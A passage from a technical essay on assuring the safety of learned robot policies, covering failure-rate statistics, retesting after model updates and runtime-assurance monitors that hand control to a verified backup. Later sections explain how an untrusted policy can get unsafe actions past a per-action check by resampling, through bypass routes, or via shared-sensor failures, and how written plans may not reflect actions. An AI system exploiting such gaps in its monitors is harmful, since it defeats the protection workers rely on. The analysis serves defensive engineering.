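However, the limit applies to an average. An average of 8 could mean eight violations in every run, or 80 in one run out of ten and none in the others. If the average (without discounting) is at most $b$, the chance that a run contains any violation is also at most $b$. With $b = 0.01$, that chance would be at most 1 in 100, which is a useful guarantee, but a limit of 8 guarantees nothing about the chance of a violation, because no probability exceeds 1. Any such guarantee also holds only for the conditions in which the average was measured.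 An unusual arrangement that turns up once in 100,000 runs hardly affects the average, however badly the robot behaves in it.

Setting the limit to zero did not prevent violations by two methods of this kind tested in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), because they learn to respect the limit by trial and error. *VLSA* (2025) adds that such training leaves nothing in place to enforce a boundary while the robot is working. The gate interlock, by contrast, acts when someone opens the gate.

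The cost also covers only what the developers thought to define. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) notes that SafeVLA's measure exists only for the simulated environment built for it. A firm that wanted to train a reel-unpacking robot this way would need its own simulation, with a cost for picking up solvent, and someone would have to anticipate that hazard to include it.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to do without handwritten costs by training a second network to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Training rewards progress on the task when the robot can, and rewards returning to safety when it is close to the point where it no longer could. Across five benchmarks, this cut the summed cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The second network learns from safety scores that a vision-language model assigns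 to the scenes. If that model misses dangerous combinations as often as the models in GuardianBench did, training will do little to teach the policy to avoid them.

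## Test evidence and what a model update does to it

Nobody can yet prove how a whole VLA will behave, and limiting average cost during training does little to rule out rare events. To support a claim about the policy itself, a builder has to run it, count the failures and calculate what the count shows.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails dangerously at a constant but unknown rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A tester who has seen none can ask how high $\lambda$ could be before such a clean record became unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%,

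$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The *rule of three* gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate after $n$ hours without a failure. A bound of $10^{-6}$ per hour, the upper end of the range for PL d, therefore takes 3 million failure-free hours. Running continuously, one robot would need 342 years and 1,000 robots would need 125 days. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Engineers can calculate an interlock's rate of hardware faults from component data, but no such data exist for a neural network's weights.

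The rule also assumes that the policy stays the same, that test conditions match those in use, and that somebody notices every failure. Independence between trials is doubtful for a fleet. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, warns that shared setups and operators can make robot trials correlated. If 1,000 robots run the same model under the same lighting, even 3 million hours reveal little about how it behaves under different lighting.

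### Butler and Finelli's infeasibility argument

This problem arose in aviation decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that no practical amount of testing could establish the failure rates required of aircraft software. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than $10^{-9}$, the mean time to failure must be at least about $10^{10}$ hours. The first failure would then take about 114,000 years on average to appear with ten copies on test, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

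The two NASA researchers also considered ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach has separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each output. The probability that versions fail together is the product of their individual failure probabilities only if they fail independently. Suppose each version fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour and two fail together at $10^{-7}$. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the joint rate was about $10^{-10}$, as independence implies. In a well-known experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint errors were much more common than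 independence predicted. A firm that uses one VLA to check another has the same problem, especially if both come from the same base model.

The argument is weaker for industrial robots than for airliners. Butler and Finelli define "ultrareliability" as fewer than $10^{-7}$ failures per hour, so a target of $10^{-6}$ falls in their moderate range. A large fleet could gather enough test evidence for that target in months. A firm with one bracket cell could not, and neither could a fleet whose model changes before the 125 days are over.

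### Reducing the hours a policy needs

Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of hours. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious way to include it. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal $\varepsilon$. The method picks the least favourable beliefs consistent with that: a 90% chance that the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$, and a 10% chance that it is just above the required bound $p$. Failure-free hours raise the odds in favour of the goal from 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. This takes

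$$n \approx \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p-\varepsilon}\ \text{hours}.$$

With $p = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the result is about 755,000 hours, a quarter of the original 3 million. Zhao and his co-authors applied the method to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the method required 69 million fatality-free miles, compared with 275 million by the rule of three. With only 10% prior confidence, it required 476 million.

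The assessor still needs a good reason to be 90% confident. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. These subsystems support a claim about the whole machine, but only for hazards they can prevent. If the robot might pick up a can of solvent and no other device would detect it, the subsystems give the assessor no reason to be confident about that hazard.

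A builder can also accept a less reliable policy by adding a separate safety function. Suppose the policy creates a dangerous situation at most once in 1,000 hours, and the safety function fails to respond at most once in 1,000 such situations. If the two failures are independent, people are left unprotected at most $10^{-6}$ times an hour. Testing the policy to $10^{-3}$ failures an hour takes 3,000 failure-free hours, which is 125 days with one robot. Testing it to $10^{-6}$ in the same time would take 1,000 robots. A short test can't establish independence, so the builder has to justify it through the design.

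Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisits a similar argument they published in 1993. They consider it legitimate to accept a less stringent requirement, provided people treat this as a decision about acceptable risk. That is more honest than setting a demanding number and then certifying the system on evidence that can't support it.

### Simulation and fleet records

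A simulator can run millions of hours of tests cheaply, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that this raises doubts about whether the simulated tests, and the software that judges the results, are trustworthy. If the simulator never renders a greasy clamp, its tests provide no evidence about how the policy would handle one, however long they run.

Researchers can correct some of the simulator's errors by running a few of the same trials on a real robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to produce valid confidence intervals by combining a few real trials with many simulated ones. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, one such method saves up to a quarter of the real trials if simulated and real results agree closely, and none if they are almost unrelated. Saving a quarter would still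 leave 2.25 million of the 3 million hours.

Robots already at work also accumulate operating hours, but their logs may lack details an assessor needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to let a vehicle continue or intervene. In an invented example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, intervening needlessly twice and missing danger twice. A coarse log would record four failures without distinguishing the two kinds. The paper proves that assessors who try to treat such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

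Even with a detailed log, if the monitor brakes and no collision follows, an analyst has to simulate what would have happened without braking. The same applies to a factory fleet whenever a worker presses the stop button just before a possible collision.

### What 50 trials can show

Most evaluations of robot policies are far smaller than any of these figures. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, note that practical constraints often limit evaluations to 10 to 60 trials. In a typical example, from *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), a robot assembled a gear in 25 of 30 trials, or 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 93%. Narrowing such an interval to plus or minus ten points takes about 100 trials in the worst case, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. For claims about unfamiliar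 objects, the number of different objects matters more than the number of trials, so 300 trials with three boxes are mainly evidence about those three boxes.

The Toyota Research Institute (TRI) ran a much more careful study. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) tested whether a policy trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned for one outperforms a policy trained only on that task. These policies resemble VLAs but have a smaller language component. The team trained them on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and ran 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

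In real trials, operators matched the scene to a reference image overlaid on the camera view so that each policy started from the same arrangement. The policies ran in random order, and the scorer didn't know which one was running. The team ran 50 real trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 recorded trials, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of them.

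The fine-tuned generalists did better overall, but even 200 trials often weren't enough to tell the policies apart on individual tasks. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned generalist was clearly better on three of 16 simulated tasks from the original training data and clearly worse on one. The TRI team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

Even the TRI study can't support a claim about rare harm. A policy that succeeded in all 50 trials could still fail in almost 6% of attempts, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

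### A failure every 100 minutes

A success rate of 99% is easier to establish, because it takes only about 300 successes in a row, or five hours of testing at 60 tasks an hour. At that pace, a policy that succeeds exactly 99% of the time fails about once every 100 minutes.

Most of those failures harm nobody. The gripper drops a bracket, sets it down crooked, or hovers until time runs out. A failure usually injures someone only if it involves a dangerous movement or object, a person is within reach, and no other protection is working. In the bracket cell, the main risk comes afterwards, when someone enters to clear the jam.

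The success rate doesn't measure what share of failures is dangerous. If one failure in 1,000 were dangerous, the cell would produce a dangerous failure about every 1,670 hours, or once in ten weeks of continuous running. A five-hour test would almost certainly not include one. The integrator therefore needs to record what each failure looked like and watch for near misses, such as a bracket swung towards the fence.

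### An edit to a program and a retrained model

Suppose an engineer raises point B in the programmed cell by 5 mm to suit a new fixture. Comparing the two program versions shows one changed number, and a search finds every movement that uses it. The engineer reruns the tests for placing a bracket and for clearance around the fixture, while earlier tests of the conveyor sensor remain valid. An edit can have unexpected effects, for example if two functions share a variable, but an engineer can trace those connections. If the program is a state machine, a model checker can also repeat the whole proof.

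If the firm instead fine-tunes a VLA on demonstrations with the new fixture, the training may adjust weights that the model uses for every task. Comparing it with the old model then shows a huge number of small changes, none of them labeled "place bracket" or anything similar. Snyder and colleagues note that nobody can determine the value of such a change from first principles, so researchers have to measure its effect.

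Training the same network twice on the same data can, by chance, produce policies with different success rates. The TRI confidence intervals cover only the trained models the team tested, because measuring the variation between training runs would have been very expensive. Ma and colleagues likewise tie each score to a specific set of weights, training recipe, control interface and evaluation program.

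Earlier test hours may still count as evidence for a new version if there is good reason to think it is no worse. Zhao and his co-authors calculated how much more testing a new version of a car would need if the old one had driven the required 69 million fatality-free miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% confidence about 170 million.

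The last figure is higher than the original requirement because the assessor no longer starts with 90% confidence in the design goal. The only link to that goal is the comparison with the old version, and there is a 20% chance that the comparison is wrong. The same calculation for the robot fleet, which originally needed 755,000 hours, gives about 200,000 extra hours at 99% confidence and 1.9 million at 80%.

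*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) covers the case where an assessor has some confidence that the system has no faults. That confidence may be reasonable for a small safety program, but hardly for a policy known to drop a bracket every 100 minutes.

Frequent updates limit the evidence available for each version. If a fleet of 1,000 robots got a new model every month, each version would run for about 730,000 hours in total. Even if no failures occurred in that time, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour. For a single cell, the bound would be about $4 \times 10^{-3}$ per hour.

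### Skills that got worse after fine-tuning

New training can damage old skills, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. *RECALL* (2026) reports an attempt to improve a policy in simulation by fine-tuning it on newly collected examples of recovering from failure. The table gives the best result from training on the new data alone and the matching result from mixing in the old data.

| Success rate (%) | New data only | Old and new data |
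|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 28.4 | 72.4 |
| Tasks with new data | 0.4 | 49.2 |
| Tasks the policy should have retained | 56.4 | 95.6 |

Training on the new data alone didn't help even with the tasks the data came from. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also reports severe forgetting after training on one set of real robot demonstrations after another, and much better results with replay of old data.

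*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence, as its title indicates. How much a model forgets evidently depends on the model and the training method, so a site can't infer this from the word "fine-tuned".

Some large score drops also need careful interpretation. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training on robot data alone reduced a model's score on POPE, a test of whether it can recognise objects in pictures, from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score around 50%. The near-zero score probably means the model had stopped giving usable answers. It doesn't show that the model could no longer use its cameras to control a robot.

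In the TRI study, one policy did much worse at a simulated task, turning a cup upside down, after being fine-tuned on it. It succeeded in only 33.5% of trials, and in 89 of 200 trials the robot never left its starting position. The robot didn't fail to move in this way when the team changed the lighting and textures, although such changes usually make a task harder.

The team also tried removing the motionless frames at the start of some demonstrations. This helped policies trained on a single task but made the generalist perform the wrong task more often. In a factory, a data clean-up that seems harmless could therefore send the arm to the wrong object.

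### What a site would have to recheck

In its October 2026 announcement, Physical Intelligence wrote that it "can update the models underpinning the API rapidly", referring to its cloud service for customers. Rapid updates clearly help a customer with a poor success rate. But a customer that has spent weeks testing a model needs to know whether that exact version will stay available, who decides when to switch, and whether the site can switch back.

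A new model leaves the gate switch, the geofence computer and the proof about the safety controller's program unchanged. The site doesn't have to test those again from scratch, provided their assumptions still hold. Runtime assurance, in which a verified backup can take over from the policy, extends this reasoning to more complex machines. The site would still have to recheck:

- **Motion.** The arm's longest stopping time may have changed, unless something outside the policy limits speed and reach.
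- **Objects and instructions.** The site should repeat the tests for every listed combination, because a good average can hide the loss of one skill.
- **Lighting, camera position and other conditions.** An update may improve the model's tolerance of one change at the expense of another.
- **Stops and visits.** The new model may trigger the safety functions or need help more often than the risk assessment assumed.

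The N-SCORE test from Snyder's group can shorten a comparison between old and new models. It scores both policies between 0 and 1 in each round of trials, so a nearly finished task earns partial credit. The evidence that policy 1 is better than policy 0 starts at $X_0 = 1$ and changes after each round:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\bigr).$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the two scores, and $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the round counts. The tester stops when $X_n$ reaches 20. If policy 1 is no better than policy 0, it does so at most 5% of the time. On data from more than 4,500 real trials and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials.

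To check whether an update made the model worse, a site can treat the old model as policy 1 and the new one as policy 0. If the evidence reaches 20, the new model is probably worse. If it doesn't, the site may have run too few trials, so the result doesn't prove that the update is harmless.

Even careful teams may skip a full retest because of its cost. After its trials, the TRI team found a coding error that had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the real experiments would have been too expensive, so the team ran a smaller check in simulation. The corrected model performed about the same under normal conditions and better under altered ones. The smaller check was reasonable for a research paper, but a factory that did the same would be running a model it had never fully tested.

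### Tracing a fault to its cause

Suppose an arm pushes a bracket into a closed clamp. In the programmed cell, a good log records the program version, the mode and the sensor readings in each cycle. If the clamp switch read "open", the investigator examines the switch and its wiring. If it read "closed", the program lacks a check or performs it incorrectly, and the investigator can find the line responsible. Rerunning the program with the recorded inputs should reproduce the error, and rerunning it with the line corrected should show that the error is gone.

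For a VLA, the investigator needs the camera images, joint angles, instruction, generated subtask and commanded actions, all with accurate times. The investigator also needs the exact weights and the random numbers from which a model like π0.5 starts each movement. Without those numbers, a replay may produce a different movement from the same images. Even with them, an exact repeat isn't certain, because policies running on graphics processors may not be fully repeatable, according to the TRI team. If the model runs in the cloud, the site also depends on the provider to keep the old version.

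With these records, the investigator can change one thing at a time. If the arm waits correctly after the investigator edits a worker's sleeve out of the image, the sleeve probably contributed to the error. This helps explain one event, but it doesn't show which other objects would have the same effect. Sometimes inspection doesn't reveal a pattern. On a plate-stacking task where fine-tuning had led to worse results than training from scratch, the TRI team watched the robot and found nothing systematic in its failures.

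Some VLAs also write a plan before they act, which seems to give the investigator an explanation. The plan can help separate planning errors from execution errors. If the plan is "wait for the clamp" and the arm moves anyway, the error is in execution. *Do What You Say* (2025) found that execution errors caused most of the task failures it studied.

However, a sensible plan may have had little effect on the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes whether written reasoning improves performance from whether it reflects the process that produced the action. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) offers a way to test whether planned waypoints, the positions the arm is supposed to pass through, affect the action. The test changes a waypoint, measures how much the action changes, and compares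 this with the variation from new random numbers alone. If the two are similar, the waypoint had almost no detectable influence. An investigator could test a written subtask the same way before treating it as evidence.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, can sometimes narrow the search further. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* combined parts of a model from different training stages to find where forgetting occurred. If an older vision-language component performed worse with a newer action component, the forgetting was in the action component. This method identifies only a large part of the network, which is much less precise than finding a faulty line of code.

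Once the investigator has found the likely cause, the firm has to fix it. In the programmed cell, that may mean adding one check for the clamp. For a VLA, the firm would typically collect demonstrations of waiting at a closed clamp and retrain the model. The new version may well handle the clamp correctly, but the firm has to test the model's other skills again.

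## Runtime assurance with a backup controller

A retrained policy needs much less retesting if another part of the machine prevents harm whatever the policy commands. In *runtime assurance*, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller and hands control to a verified backup when necessary. The classic version is the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented it in 1998 as a way to upgrade a control system safely while it runs, and Sha returned to it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The 2021 tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* notes that methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers. Runtime assurance lets a firm use a new controller before such methods exist.

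### Acting while the backup can still recover

In the bracket cell, the VLA would be the untrusted controller. The backup could be a short program that brakes the arm and then retracts it from the fixture. Engineers first calculate $R$, the set of positions and speeds from which this backup can always prevent a collision with a closed clamp. They need no knowledge of the VLA to do so. In every control cycle:

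1. The VLA proposes an action $u$.
2. The monitor predicts $f(x,u)$, the state to which this action would take the arm from its current state $x$.
3. If $f(x,u)$ lies in $R$, the monitor passes the action to the motors.
4. If it doesn't, the backup takes over and keeps control until the arm is well inside $R$ again.

The proof follows the same pattern as the one for the cell's three-mode safety controller, and it holds regardless of how good the VLA is. The arm starts in $R$, no admitted action takes it out of $R$, and the backup prevents a collision from anywhere in $R$.

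Suppose the clamp is closed and the arm is moving towards the fixture at 1 m/s. The backup can slow it at 5 m/s², so the arm needs 10 cm to stop. The VLA outputs 50 actions a second, and the arm covers 2 cm during each one. At 13 cm from the fixture, the monitor allows another action, because the arm will still have 11 cm left. At 11 cm, it blocks the next action, which would leave only 9 cm, too little to stop in. The backup brakes, and the arm stops 1 cm short of the fixture. A real monitor must also account for measurement error and the delay before the brakes act, as the geofence computer does.

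The firm could use its old bracket program as the backup, which could finish the transfer instead of stopping it. But that program only works if the arm starts from a taught point with the bracket held in a known way, and the VLA may hand over control with the bracket dangling from one corner. Braking and retracting works from many more states, so with that backup the monitor can intervene later and leave the VLA more freedom.

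Engineers can calculate $R$ in advance and store it, so the monitor only has to look up the predicted state. The monitor can instead simulate the backup's recovery in every cycle and admit an action only if the simulated recovery succeeds. The tutorial's terms for these methods are explicit and implicit monitoring, respectively.

### Collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is in effect a Simplex system. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may pass out in a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. The backup controller performs a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software predicts a collision from navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a digital terrain map, and commands the manoeuvre at the last instant.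 Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that repeatedly took control too early would be useless to them. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists activation only when necessary as one of the design requirements.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since it entered service in late 2014, and reports that more than 600 US Air Force F-16s carry it. One of those pilots was a student with the Arizona Air National Guard who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright as the student came round and helped pull up.

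Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The saves can't confirm that estimate, because they leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent, but they do show that a backup can take control at the right moment in ordinary service, over many years and many aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reported that the service was still expanding and upgrading the system in the spring. On 2 December, Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) ("For tens of millions of dollars") reported that Lockheed Martin will supply it to Israel's defence ministry.

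Avoiding the ground in an F-16 is a favourable case, since the ground doesn't move and is already mapped. AFRL attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions, which Auto GCAS does not prevent. A companion system for avoiding these did well in flight tests in 2017, but it needs a fast, encrypted data link for aircraft to share their positions, and the laboratory described the lack of one as the only gap keeping the system out of service. A worker crossing the bracket cell moves, as another aircraft does, so the monitor needs fresh measurements of the worker's position and can't rely on a stored map.

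### A learned driver on a delivery robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Simplex on a wheeled robot intended for parcel delivery. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path, roughly the room it would have on a pavement. Its backup was a conventional path-following rule in two versions. The 1 m/s version could recover from more states, while the 1.5 m/s version generally returned the robot to its path sooner.

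Before the robot drove, the researchers divided its possible states into small cells, each covering a range of distances from the path and a range of headings. For each cell, they calculated whether the backup controller would bring the robot back without crossing the limit. This took about 100 minutes per version on a laptop. During driving, the monitor's check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

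The researchers then made the untrusted controller fail deliberately, reversing its steering for three seconds at a time in 4,000 simulated runs. The simulation used the same equations as the proof, and the monitor kept the robot within 0.982 metres with a one-step lookahead. The real robot behaved very differently. The table totals the results of the fault tests on circular tracks across all combinations of backup and curvature.

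| Look-ahead | Backup interventions | Violations of the limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration, so the real robot needed more room to recover than the proof assumed. Looking further ahead compensates for this by making the monitor switch earlier. A more detailed simulation that included slip had suggested that 10 steps would be enough, but the real robot broke the limit three times at that setting. At 15 steps it had no violations in 70 interventions, but this is modest evidence, because by the rule of three the violation rate could still be as high as about 4% per intervention. The proof remains correct for its equations, but the protection on the real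 robot came from a margin that the researchers found by trial.

In the final test, the robot was steered by a neural network trained to imitate recordings of a person driving it manually. Over three runs on an urban track, the largest deviations were between 0.37 and 0.41 metres. The backup intervened about once per run, for just over a second at most. The result is encouraging, but the network rarely drove badly enough to need the backup, so the runs barely tested it. Jäger and colleagues used a look-ahead of 12 steps for these runs, a setting they had not tried in the fault tests.

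Extending the method to an arm would be much harder. The path-following problem has two quantities, distance and heading, and dividing each into 32 ranges gives 1,024 cells to check. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so the same division gives about $10^{21}$ cells. An implicit monitor avoids checking every cell by simulating one recovery at a time, but the simulation has to be accurate and finish within the control cycle.

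### When the safety argument no longer depends on the policy

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out the conditions under which a builder can replace the policy without repeating the safety argument. They describe the monitor as a gate, meaning software that admits or rejects proposed actions. (It has nothing to do with the gate in the cell's fence.)

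A natural way to build a software gate is to test each proposed action separately. Suppose the test wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions, and the arm is in a situation where everything the policy proposes is unsafe. A single proposal gets through with a probability of 5%. But many systems ask for another proposal after each rejection and carry out the first one that passes. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through within $k$ attempts is

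$$1-(1-0.05)^k.$$

For 10 candidates the probability is $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$, and for 50 it is 0.92. This can happen even if the policy isn't hostile, because a model like π0.5 starts every movement from new random numbers and so can produce 50 different candidates from the same camera images.

If the test's errors aren't independent, the result could be better or worse. If the test errs on either all the candidates or none of them, the chance of an unsafe action stays at 5% however many are tried. If it never errs on more than one candidate, the chance is 50% with 10 candidates and 100% with 20. An engineer who knows only that the test has a 5% error rate can't tell which of these applies.

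The remedy is to certify a whole set of actions at once. Before the policy chooses, the software gate calculates which actions are safe in the current situation. In the bracket cell, it might admit any movement that leaves the arm enough distance to stop before the fixture. If every action in the set is safe, the policy cannot get an unsafe one through, however many times it tries. If a faulty measurement puts an unsafe action in the set, a single attempt may cause harm. The probability to estimate is therefore that the set contains any unsafe action. Safety filters based on barrier functions, which correct an action instead of handing over control, already calculate such a set.

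Wan and colleagues prove that this probability equals the highest probability with which any policy can take an unsafe action. A policy whose actions must come from the set can take an unsafe one only if the set contains one, and a policy that knew everything and chose the most harmful option would take one whenever the set did. Certifying the whole set is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee on admitted actions that holds for every possible policy. In this theorem, an action is "unsafe" if the backup could no longer guarantee recovery afterwards, which doesn't always lead to an accident.

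The policy must also have no other route to the motors. An integrator could easily create one by accident, such as a maintenance port that accepts motion commands or a rule that skips the check when the policy's reported confidence is high. That rule would leave a policy unchecked when it was confident but wrong. The F-16 has such a route by design, because the pilot can override Auto GCAS. This is reasonable for a trained person who can look out of the window, but it means the guarantee depends on how the pilot uses the override.

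Finally, the builder needs a certified backup for whenever the policy proposes nothing from the set. Over a run of $T$ decisions, the full guarantee is

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta,$$

where $\alpha_t$ limits the chance that the set contains an unsafe action at decision $t$, and $\eta$ is the chance that the assumptions behind the backup fail. A policy that acts 50 times a second makes 180,000 decisions an hour. For a bound of $10^{-6}$ over that hour, each $\alpha_t$ would have to average less than about $6 \times 10^{-12}$, even with a perfect backup. By the rule of three, demonstrating that through tests would take more than 500 billion decisions without an error. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the set by fixed rules that leave nothing to chance. The remaining uncertainty then lies in the measurements of the machine's state, and engineers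 can bound it once for the whole period instead of at every decision.

This theorem would help most with model updates. A site could retrain the VLA or buy one from another supplier, and the site's safety argument about collisions with the clamp would stay valid as long as nobody changed the measurements, the software gate or the backup. The new model might still drop more brackets or need the backup more often. It might also pick up solvent, if the engineers never defined that as unsafe. The theorem covers only a single software gate in front of all the motors. A mobile robot with separate gates for its arm and its wheels needs a new analysis, because an arm movement may be safe only while the wheels stand still.

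The whole argument also assumes that the physical model is correct. The 11-metre deviation in the delivery robot's tests happened because the assumptions that $\eta$ covers failed, and no rule about sets of actions would have prevented it.

### Two situations that look the same

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any software gate can do with incomplete information. Suppose two sealed boxes look identical, but one contains reels of components and the other contains cans of solvent. The robot may put the reels on a shelf above a heater, but not the solvent. The gate receives the same information about both boxes, so if it lets 95% of the reel boxes through, it also lets 95% of the solvent boxes through. It can't reliably block the solvent without also blocking most of the reels, and more pictures of the outside of the boxes would not change this.

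If the two boxes usually look slightly different, the software gate can do slightly better, but its advantage can't exceed the difference in the evidence. Adding a sensor that can tell them apart, such as a barcode reader, increases that difference. Without such a sensor, the integrator has to arrange things so that the software doesn't need to decide. The site can keep solvent off the conveyor, the robot can put every sealed box on a shelf that is safe for both, or the backup can set the box aside for a person to open.

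### Multiplying two layers

A monitor multiplies the protection just as a separate safety function does. If the policy issues unsafe commands at a rate $\lambda$, and the monitor misses a fraction $q$ of them, the rate of unsafe commands that reach the motors is

$$\lambda_{\text{unprotected}} = \lambda \times q.$$

With the earlier figures of one unsafe command per 1,000 hours and one miss per 1,000 unsafe commands, the result is again $10^{-6}$ per hour. The fraction $q$ has to apply to the commands the policy actually gets wrong. A monitor might miss one unsafe command in 1,000 on a varied set of tests but many more in evening light, which may be when the policy makes most of its mistakes.

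A common-cause failure undoes much of this gain. Suppose 1% of the policy's unsafe commands occur because grease covers the camera, and the monitor relies on the same camera. The monitor misses all of those and one in 1,000 of the rest:

$$q = 0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.011.$$

The unprotected rate rises to about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, eleven times the original figure. Improving the monitor's software hardly helps, because even a monitor that made no errors when the camera was clean would leave a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour. Replacing the monitor's camera with a clamp switch removes almost all of the increase.

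Running the backup controller on a separate computer is not enough if both computers receive the same image. The two layers may also share a power supply, a clock, an estimate of the robot's position, or an engineer's wrong idea about how the clamp works. A learned monitor may have been trained on the same recordings as the policy and have the same blind spots. An integrator can list everything each layer needs to work, then deliberately disable each item that appears on both lists to check whether the machine still stops. A failed test proves that the backup does not protect against that fault, but passing every test covers only the faults that somebody thought to try.

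Protective layers can complement each other when they address different errors. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, working for Hitachi, put several protective measures around a learned motion planner for a robot arm. Its *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes tests, run only in simulation, of 10,000 scenarios in which the arm moved a workpiece while a worker entered its space in different ways. Each measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and all of them together did better than any one alone. The measures sometimes intervened when the planner would have managed safely by itself, but Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

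### Three ways to stop

A backup has to bring the machine to a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. For the fenced arm, that is a standstill. The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways to stop:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the motors immediately. The machine coasts or its mechanical brakes engage, and software has no control over the path it takes while slowing down.
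- **Category 1** brakes the machine under control and cuts the power once it stands still. Many arms stop this way when someone opens the gate.
- **Category 2** also brakes under control, but leaves the power on. The motors hold the position, so something has to watch for unexpected movement.

A category 0 stop relies on the fewest things working, which makes it attractive as a last resort. A builder can also start a category 1 stop and cut the power at once if the arm doesn't slow down as expected.

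For some machines, stopping creates a hazard. A gripper that holds parts by suction may drop them when its pump loses power. In the bracket cell, a spring could keep the gripper closed during a power cut, but holding on is the worst response if the gripper has closed on a worker's hand. The designer therefore has to consider what the gripper might be holding, and a generalist policy adds to the possibilities. Stopping a wheel loader with its bucket raised over a truck is also hazardous, because dropping the load is unsafe and so is leaving it in the air for long.

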